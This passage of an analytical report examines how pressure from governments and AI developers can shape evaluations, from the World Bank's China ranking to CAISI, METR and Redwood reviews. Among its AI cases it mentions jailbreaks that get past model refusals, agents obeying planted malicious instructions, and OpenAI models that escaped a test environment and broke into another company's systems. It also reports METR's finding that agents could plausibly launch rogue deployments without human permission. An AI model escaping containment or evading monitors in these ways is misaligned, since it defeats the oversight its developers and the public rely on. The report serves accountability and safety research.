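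The ministry replaced the protocol with binding rules, the *Regeling wetenschappelijke onafhankelijkheid WODC* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2019). Ministers may no longer give the institute instructions about methods, the choice of contractor, content, results or publication. Anyone with views on a study in progress must send them to the researchers through the supervisory committee, so the ministry could not lawfully get a summary rewritten after a phone call, as it did in 2013. The director must publish results within six weeks of accepting them, and the ministry must show the director its response to a study before publishing it. Ministry staff must supply the information the institute needs, and the institute can spend at least a tenth of its ministry budget on research that nobody requested. The WODC also moved out of the ministry's building and got a new director. It remains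 part of the ministry, though, and the minister still appoints and dismisses its advisory board.

Paul 't Hart, an outside adviser, monitored the changes for two years. In his final report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek* ("Back to Common Sense and Good Conversation"), dated September 2021, he wrote that he had found no new cases of improper influence. WODC staff felt that the rules gave them something to fall back on. These findings are encouraging but come from a mild test, since he relied largely on surveys and conversations with the people involved, and only 72 of 125 respondents completed his last questionnaire. Some staff also told him that certain officials still behaved as if they "didn't get the memo". A great deal of the ministry's research never passes through the WODC, because the rules do not cover the ministry's executive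 agencies or its long-standing arrangements with other institutes, so an official who wants a friendlier answer may be able to ask someone else.

### The World Bank's country rankings

For 17 years the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which scored and ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. The method was supposed to protect the ranking, because a specialist team applied the same published indicators to every country. In its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020), the World Bank stressed that it had designed the indicators "with no single country in mind".

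In October 2017 the team was about to publish the 2018 edition, in which China would have fallen to 85th place. The Bank's leaders were then asking member governments for more capital and needed China's support. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* summarises what investigators later found. In the days before publication, staff looked at ways to raise the ranking, such as adding Hong Kong's data to China's. When that did not work, they changed three indicators, covering starting a business, the legal rights of lenders and borrowers, and paying taxes. China came out 78th, the same place as the year before.

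Nobody outside the Bank could see this. Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the previous edition as the Bank's chief economist, had already said that country rankings were too easy to manipulate. He argues in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events proved him right, though he is a party to the dispute. Staff who had worked on the ranking told investigators they felt they couldn't refuse the Bank's top officials without risking their jobs. In June 2020 employees reported the irregularities internally, and the World Bank paused the next edition and began several reviews.

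Its corrections, published that December, show that the effect was uneven. China should have been 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have been 63rd instead of 62nd, and the altered data had moved Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th. The ranking of the United Arab Emirates did not change. The distortion was small for most of these countries, but a government that wants to announce progress may care about a single place.

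The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to establish who was responsible. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators reviewed some 80,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In September 2021 the board released their findings (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the Bank ended the series. Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report* quotes the conclusion that the changes to China's data appeared to come from "two distinct types of pressure". Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pushed to change the method, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers pushed to change particular data points.

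These findings come from investigators, not a court, and some are stronger than others. The investigators inferred Kim's role, writing that the president's office had acted "presumably at the direction of" Kim. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her. Her lawyer complained that investigators had not told her she was a subject of the inquiry and had given her no proper chance to respond. In October 2021 the Fund's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and she kept her job. No one seriously disputes that the data for China changed, but who wanted it changed and what they said to the team remain in dispute.

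The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024 with 50 economies. The Bank publishes the manual, the detailed data and the means to recalculate the scores, and it combines answers from experts with surveys of companies. It scores different aspects of the business climate separately and gives no overall ranking. Dropping the ranking is probably an important protection, because a finance minister has no single number to ask about. Outsiders can use the published data to catch a score that does not follow from the answers, but not an answer that someone altered before it went into the database.

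### The intelligence assessment of Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The legal argument depended on the factual claim that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. Intelligence agencies had already concluded in February that it was not. Trump announced the answer before asking for further analysis, the same sequence that the Ninth Circuit criticised in the whaling case.

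American intelligence analysts have strong protections on paper. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required analysis to be independent of political considerations and ordered the intelligence director to appoint someone to hear analysts' complaints about bias.

In late March Joe Kent, chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, asked the National Intelligence Council to look at the question again. The council writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies. In a 3 April email that *The New York Times* obtained, he asked for "some rewriting" and more analysis so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump.

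Managers can legitimately ask analysts to reconsider, and good managers often do. In that email, though, Kent cited how others might use the document politically, which is not evidence about Venezuela. He could have pointed to a missing source or a weak inference instead.

In their revised memorandum of 7 April, the analysts kept their conclusion that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts agreed on the main point but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a nonprofit, obtained the memorandum through a freedom of information request and published it in early May.

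About a week later, news organisations reported that Gabbard had removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told reporters that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. The timing makes his explanation plausible, but it is an allegation. The emails in which Kent asked for a rewrite and gave his reasons don't show why Gabbard removed the two officials.

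### Where the protections gave way

| Case | Safeguard that failed first | What revealed the problem | Time from pressure to publicity | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WODC | Supervisory committee, bypassed by phone | A researcher's complaint, broadcast on television | About four and a half years | Binding rules; two years of monitoring found no new case |
| Doing Business | Separation of the data team from the Bank's leaders | Internal reports by staff | Almost three years | Series ended; successor publishes its data |
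| Tren de Aragua | Rule that analysis must be independent of politics | A records request and leaked emails | About six weeks | Two officials removed; council moved to Gabbard's headquarters |

In each case the safeguard that failed was a rule about how to produce the work, and someone who needed a different answer could still contact the people producing it. Of the three reforms, only the Dutch rules of 2019 address this contact directly, by requiring comments on a study to go through the supervisory committee. Gabbard moved the council from the CIA's headquarters to her own, saying this would help her hold it accountable, whereas the Dutch ministry had moved its researchers out of the building to support their independence. Moving offices probably matters less than Gabbard or the ministry hoped. One WODC employee told Hertogh's committee that moving the institute to Australia would not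 help if people kept giving in.

Formal complaint channels worked poorly. The Dutch researcher used several without success until her letter reached a television programme. The World Bank's channels eventually worked, but nearly three years after the 2018 edition came out, long after governments and investors had read its rankings. In the American case, outsiders learned of the pressure through a journalist's sources and a records law that the intelligence agencies do not control. Leaks are unreliable because they require someone willing to risk their career or prosecution.

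The amount of damage also differed. China's published rank changed by seven places, the Dutch summary became softer while the data stayed in the report, and the American conclusion did not change. One possible reason is that the changes would have needed different numbers of people to cooperate. A few staff could alter the inputs to a ranking without anyone outside noticing, but the council's memorandum represented several agencies that had already taken a position. Three cases are too few to establish this. They also became public only because somebody complained, leaked or asked for documents, so the sample leaves out any conclusions that analysts changed quietly.

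Of these reforms, only the American protections have so far faced a hard test, in which a minister or president badly needs a particular answer and an institute refuses to give it. In that test, in 2025, the analysts' conclusion held, and the two officials in charge of it lost their posts. The Dutch monitoring ended in 2021, and its result doesn't show whether officials have stopped applying pressure or have learned to take sensitive questions elsewhere. *Business Ready* has no overall ranking for a government to fight over, so it may never face the pressure that ended its predecessor.

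## How exposed are governments' own evaluations of AI systems?

The Dutch research institute and the American intelligence analysts had written protections, even if officials found ways around them. The US government's main tester of AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no law of its own to rely on. It is a small division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it got its present name in 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence".

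### A testing centre with no statute

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but very little authority. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and no official or company has to act on its findings. Because CAISI's duties are not set by statute, an administration can change them without asking Congress. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write those duties into law and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year.

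The US centre's mandate combines testing AI systems with promoting American technology. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates American and "adversary" systems and is industry's main point of contact in government. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A finding that an American model is dangerous could make those last two jobs harder.

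The centre also has little funding. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason for his resignation, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and Raman, who runs the parent institute, became acting director. An acting director with another full-time job is in a weak position to refuse a request from the White House, though there is no evidence that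 Raman has had to.

Officials also reduced what the public could see. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page was gone within a week. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. Testing continued internally. The people who described the instruction saw it as part of a contest over who would control model evaluation, and none of them said that a particular result had caused it.

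The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. But NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three model evaluations released after the June instruction, in July and September, all of Chinese models. The latest evaluations on the list devoted to American models date from before the 2025 renaming. The centre also still publishes technical guidance, including a draft open for comment until February 2027. Officials may have lifted the halt in July or exempted foreign models from it. Either way, the public now gets very little about the systems American companies are releasing, though it still gets reports about systems the administration distrusts.

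The Associated Press article, published on 8 November, also cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article does not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which would justify more secrecy and executive discretion. The article gives no example of a finding being changed.

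Others told the Associated Press that moving closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independence without influence has not achieved much. In June 2026 Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models, Mythos and Fable, worldwide for 18 days. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Since then the White House's new AI task force has started to consider how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, which would require a centre the White House listens to. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their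 work" (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

The trouble is that the line to the White House is informal. A formal line, with written instructions that Congress could ask to see, would offer the same influence. An informal one works like the phone call to the director of the Dutch institute, which outsiders learned about only because a researcher complained. A centre will also attract more pressure once its findings start to matter.

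### The red-teaming study that NIST did not publish

Expected pressure can also affect an evaluation, even if nobody has applied any yet. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, the testing organisation led by Rumman Chowdhury, ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which about 40 AI researchers tried to break AI systems. Deliberate attacks of this kind, called red-teaming, are a standard way to find weaknesses before criminals do. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a tool for building AI models, a generator of video avatars and a security product. Representatives of the companies attended.

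The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, gives examples. Llama shared information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems leaked personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for AI risks, and participants found some of its categories too vague to use.

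NIST completed a report but never released it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials acted while Biden was still president, without the new administration having to ask. One participant suspected resistance to topics associated with diversity programmes, and another theory is that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. All of these sources are anonymous, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden as well, so the change of president may not fully explain the decision.

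In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan called for similar testing. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework that the exercise had used. NIST's list of CAISSI's publications, which runs to late 2026, does not include the study. Some of the 139 attacks will be out of date by now because companies have replaced the models. But at the time, other developers could have used the finding about less widely tested languages.

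### Evaluations of Chinese models

Before CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek, officials had made clear what they hoped it would find. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* describes the June 2025 instructions, which told CAISI to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control). The AI Action Plan then directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI released the DeepSeek evaluation at the end of September, and Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

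CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some of these were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

- On software engineering and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. This was the widest gap in capability.
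- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their way, for example by sending phishing emails. This happened in a simulated environment.
- With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, that same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
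- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Some of these findings can support more than others. The jailbreak result is believable, because researchers at Cisco had reported earlier that year that DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. The cost comparison depends on a single American model, and a different choice could have changed the result. The narratives test is close to a loaded question, because Chinese law and Chinese training data make it very likely that a Chinese model will do worse on Chinese government narratives, and CAISI's instructions don't include a matching test of American ones. The result is useful to someone choosing a model for a news service, but it can't show which country's models are more slanted overall.

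Lutnick also claimed more than the tests showed. A model that strangers can easily trick is a security risk, but it isn't evidence that the developer is hostile, and the headline findings did not include a backdoor. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), objected at the time that the evaluation presented ordinary weaknesses as a foreign threat. Readers who saw only Lutnick's summary could easily have missed the difference between a security weakness and hostile intent. Advocates of restrictions on Chinese AI have since repeated the 12-times figure as evidence of a threat from Beijing.

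The later reports are better documented and less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from another Chinese company. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. An assessor who wanted the model to look weak could have left out the prompt unnoticed. The results depend heavily on the subject.

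| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on software) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI only | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | Public | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
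| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | Public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matches the American models in mathematics and on one of the science tests but is far behind them in hacking and software. The gap varies partly because the easier tests no longer distinguish between good models. CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates a candidate's ability from which questions they get right and how hard those questions are. The method accounts for difficulty, but CAISI still chooses the questions. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier.

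Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI replied that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built, whose questions could not have leaked into training data. Keeping a test private prevents such leaks, but it also means that neither Z.ai nor anyone else outside CAISI can check the result.

The comparison of safeguards has a different weakness. CAISI tested the public versions of the American models, which include extra filters that the developers run on their own servers. It tested GLM-5.2 as a downloaded file, and warns in its report that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk that a criminal downloads the model, but it is less informative for a business choosing between two online services.

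Other testers have reached similar conclusions about the hacking gap. CAISI, the American government's institute, judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. UK AISI's tests gave the same result for narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks they put GLM-5.2 level with the still older Opus 4.5, a gap of up to seven months. CAISI's estimate was therefore, if anything, more favorable to the Chinese model. The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. A joint test is weaker confirmation than two separate ones because any shared mistake would affect both institutes.

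For GLM-5.3, the successor model, NIST estimated a gap of about four months. The security firm Irregular also found it behind the leading American models. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if buyers and officials find open-weight models alarming.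 But its results also make the Chinese model look nearly as capable as its own, which does not obviously help its sales.

The earlier calculation about dictated reports applies in reverse here, because the administration would like to hear that Chinese models are weak and unsafe. CAISI's findings in favour of Chinese models therefore deserve the most trust. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, and that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. These findings are good evidence that in July 2026 the staff were still reporting what they measured. They don't show what happens to results on American models, which the public hasn't seen.

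### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in early 2026 looks like a conclusion reached before the assessment. The label is meant to let the military exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or subvert its systems. A company given this label can lose far more than one contract, because other military contractors may have to stop using its products too.

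The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree and threatened to designate it if it did not. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced on social media the same day that he was directing his department to make the designation. The formal notice followed in the first week of March. The law calls for a risk assessment and a written determination, and the department completed its determination only after the announcement.

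Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in the federal district court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had retaliated against it for taking the disagreement public. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, which was hearing the case under the other statute, declined to suspend that designation during the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm but gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict.

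The government treated the refusal itself as evidence for the designation. It argued that a supplier that insists on its own limits might alter its model or switch it off during an operation, and that commanders can't plan around that. Anthropic answered that it could do neither once the model was running on the military's own systems. The government's worry is reasonable for a military buyer, but it would usually be a reason to choose another supplier, and the designation goes well beyond that.

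The order of events doesn't prove that nobody had examined the risk, since officials could have discussed it for weeks without writing an assessment. The threat is harder to reconcile with a genuine assessment of the risk. If Anthropic had signed, the Pentagon would apparently have gone on using the same model from the same engineers, so the result depended on a negotiation, not on anything an assessor could have found in the technology. The government can reply that signing would have shown the company to be reliable. The preliminary rulings did not settle which reading is right, or whether any official had advised against the designation before Hegseth announced it, which would be the best evidence of whether the assessment could have come out differently.

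### Britain, the United Nations and the rules for buying AI

The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and also has no direct regulatory powers. It is close to politicians, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in 2025, previously ran AI at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Yet Transformer reports that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

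So closeness to the head of government doesn't by itself stop a testing body from producing unwelcome findings. More money and staff probably explain much of the difference. It may also help that the companies are foreign, because a British minister has less to lose when an American model fails a test. But the institute depends on those companies for early access, and it hasn't had to publish a result that would wreck a British government launch.

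More testers under different governments would make it harder for one government to control the evidence. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a state centre for "independent" testing of advanced AI on 10 November 2026. A governor can want a particular answer as much as a president can, but the two will often want different answers, so their testers would not be under the same pressure.

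The United Nations instead set up a panel of forty experts from many countries, who review existing evidence and don't test systems themselves. Its preliminary report led to a dispute about whether the panel could call itself independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the UN's member states appoint the panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist, and that its secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy agenda. The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and contains no declarations of the members' interests. It also warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

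Tucker and his co-authors say that none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that readers can't check. They are particularly worried about how the report handles disagreement. It presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point", so readers can't tell who objected to what. They also ask whether governments can edit the panel's output, as they do at the UN's climate panel, where member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Government approval could also help the panel, because governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes partly from someone who wanted it to exist.

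Governments also buy AI systems, and American rules sometimes leave the evaluation to the seller. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. They can supply summary documents and benchmark scores they choose, and the channel it requires for complaints about biased output usually leads to the vendor. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", which matters because most of the big developers already had contracts. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had lobbied for independent evaluation, but more than 20 procurement officials she interviewed also wanted it.

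An earlier memo from the same office, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI systems. The newer memo complements it but doesn't repeat the requirement, so an agency could still insist on an outside test, but one in a hurry could accept the vendor's scores. CAISI has also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation of models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. That would put a government tester between the seller and the buyer, although the tester would work for the same administration that chose the supplier.

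## How far can AI developers steer the evaluations they commission?

An outsider can't examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer allows it, so the developer can attach conditions. It decides which systems the assessors may use and for how long, whom they may question, and what they must keep secret. It normally sees a draft of the report and, depending on the agreement, may be able to delete passages, or delay or block publication. It also decides whether to invite the same assessors back.

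These powers have legitimate uses. A full account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and a developer has reason to worry about trade secrets when its assessors also work with its rivals. Attackers have already targeted METR, which does much of this work. According to METR's *Updates*, they stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a right to delete secrets also lets a developer delete the evidence for an unwelcome finding, and someone who reads only the published text can't tell which the developer deleted.

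The brief can favour the developer too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. An assessor with that brief starts from the company's claim, much as British academics did when a department had written their questions. This does little harm if the assessor can also report that the claim fails, so the right to publish is very important.

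AI developers have little financial hold over METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR lives on donations and takes no fees from developers, although they give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still needs a company's permission to look inside it, which donors can't provide.

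### From approving reports to redacting them

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for approval. The terms were looser for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned deletions and asked METR to comment publicly on the deletions. METR judged that they were small and, on balance, justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about the evidence behind one set of deletions.

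METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that it expected its judgment to rest on. Anthropic also revised its report during the review. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raised 3 and 9, some of them new. Fixing mistakes is one purpose of a review, but the public saw a better argument than the one METR first received. METR disclosed the totals in a footnote.

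METR (2026) was more open about the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

OpenAI's terms that summer were stricter. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary and, unlike in some earlier work, the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so. The summary came out ten weeks after the exercise ended. By then OpenAI had told the assessors that it had fixed the problems affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

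METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. These limits affected what was in the report, whether or not OpenAI edited it.

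### Four companies and one public report

METR's most ambitious attempt to limit developers' control over its evaluations was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the joint public report last. No company had the right to approve that text, but they all received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

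METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

A company could leave METR's project without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information, so it could read its private report before deciding. As an invented example, suppose 30% of the private reports in a project like this are unfavourable, and half of the companies that receive one leave. Of every 100 companies, 15 would leave, and only 15 of the remaining 85, or about 18%, would have an unfavourable report. Readers would not know that any had left. There is no sign that a company left METR's project, but a departure would not have been made public.

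Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR told readers about a deletion only where it considered the deletion highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR's work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and it wrote that this had affected the design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because it considered them "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

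METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions. It said the missing material was marginal, because the claims it dropped were weak or irrelevant and it flagged any deletion it thought mattered to the conclusions. That is a reasonable defence, but METR decided what was marginal while trying to stay on good terms with the companies. The research on auditors suggests that people in that position settle borderline cases in the client's favour without noticing. It would help to know whether METR also dropped equally weak claims that favoured the companies.

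The main finding is easier to trust because all four companies would presumably have preferred to hear that their agents could not start a rogue deployment at all. An unwelcome finding keeps most of its value even when readers suspect pressure. The need for good relations seems mainly to have limited the detail that readers received, and they know that detail is missing only because METR volunteered this. Above all, they cannot tell which company had the weakest controls, which a customer or regulator might want to know more than the state of the whole industry.

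### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

Pressure should be easier to spot when an assessor reviews a developer's own argument, because everyone knows which conclusion the developer wants. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

In its review, dated 8 May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before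 automating it completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported since the release that the model had automated any of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

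METR expected Anthropic to change the report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. It explained the differences in an appendix and recommended that readers use the original. If METR had published only the updated review, that review could have described the improved report accurately, but outsiders would not have known that the report's first version fell short. Readers of the Dutch cannabis study had no such record of what the summary had said before the ministry objected.

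METR believed Anthropic's conclusion and would have misled people if it had criticised the argument without saying so, although a suspicious reader might say that METR rescued the conclusion by finding better evidence for it. This was a fairly easy test of METR's independence. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so no release depended on the review, and METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk.

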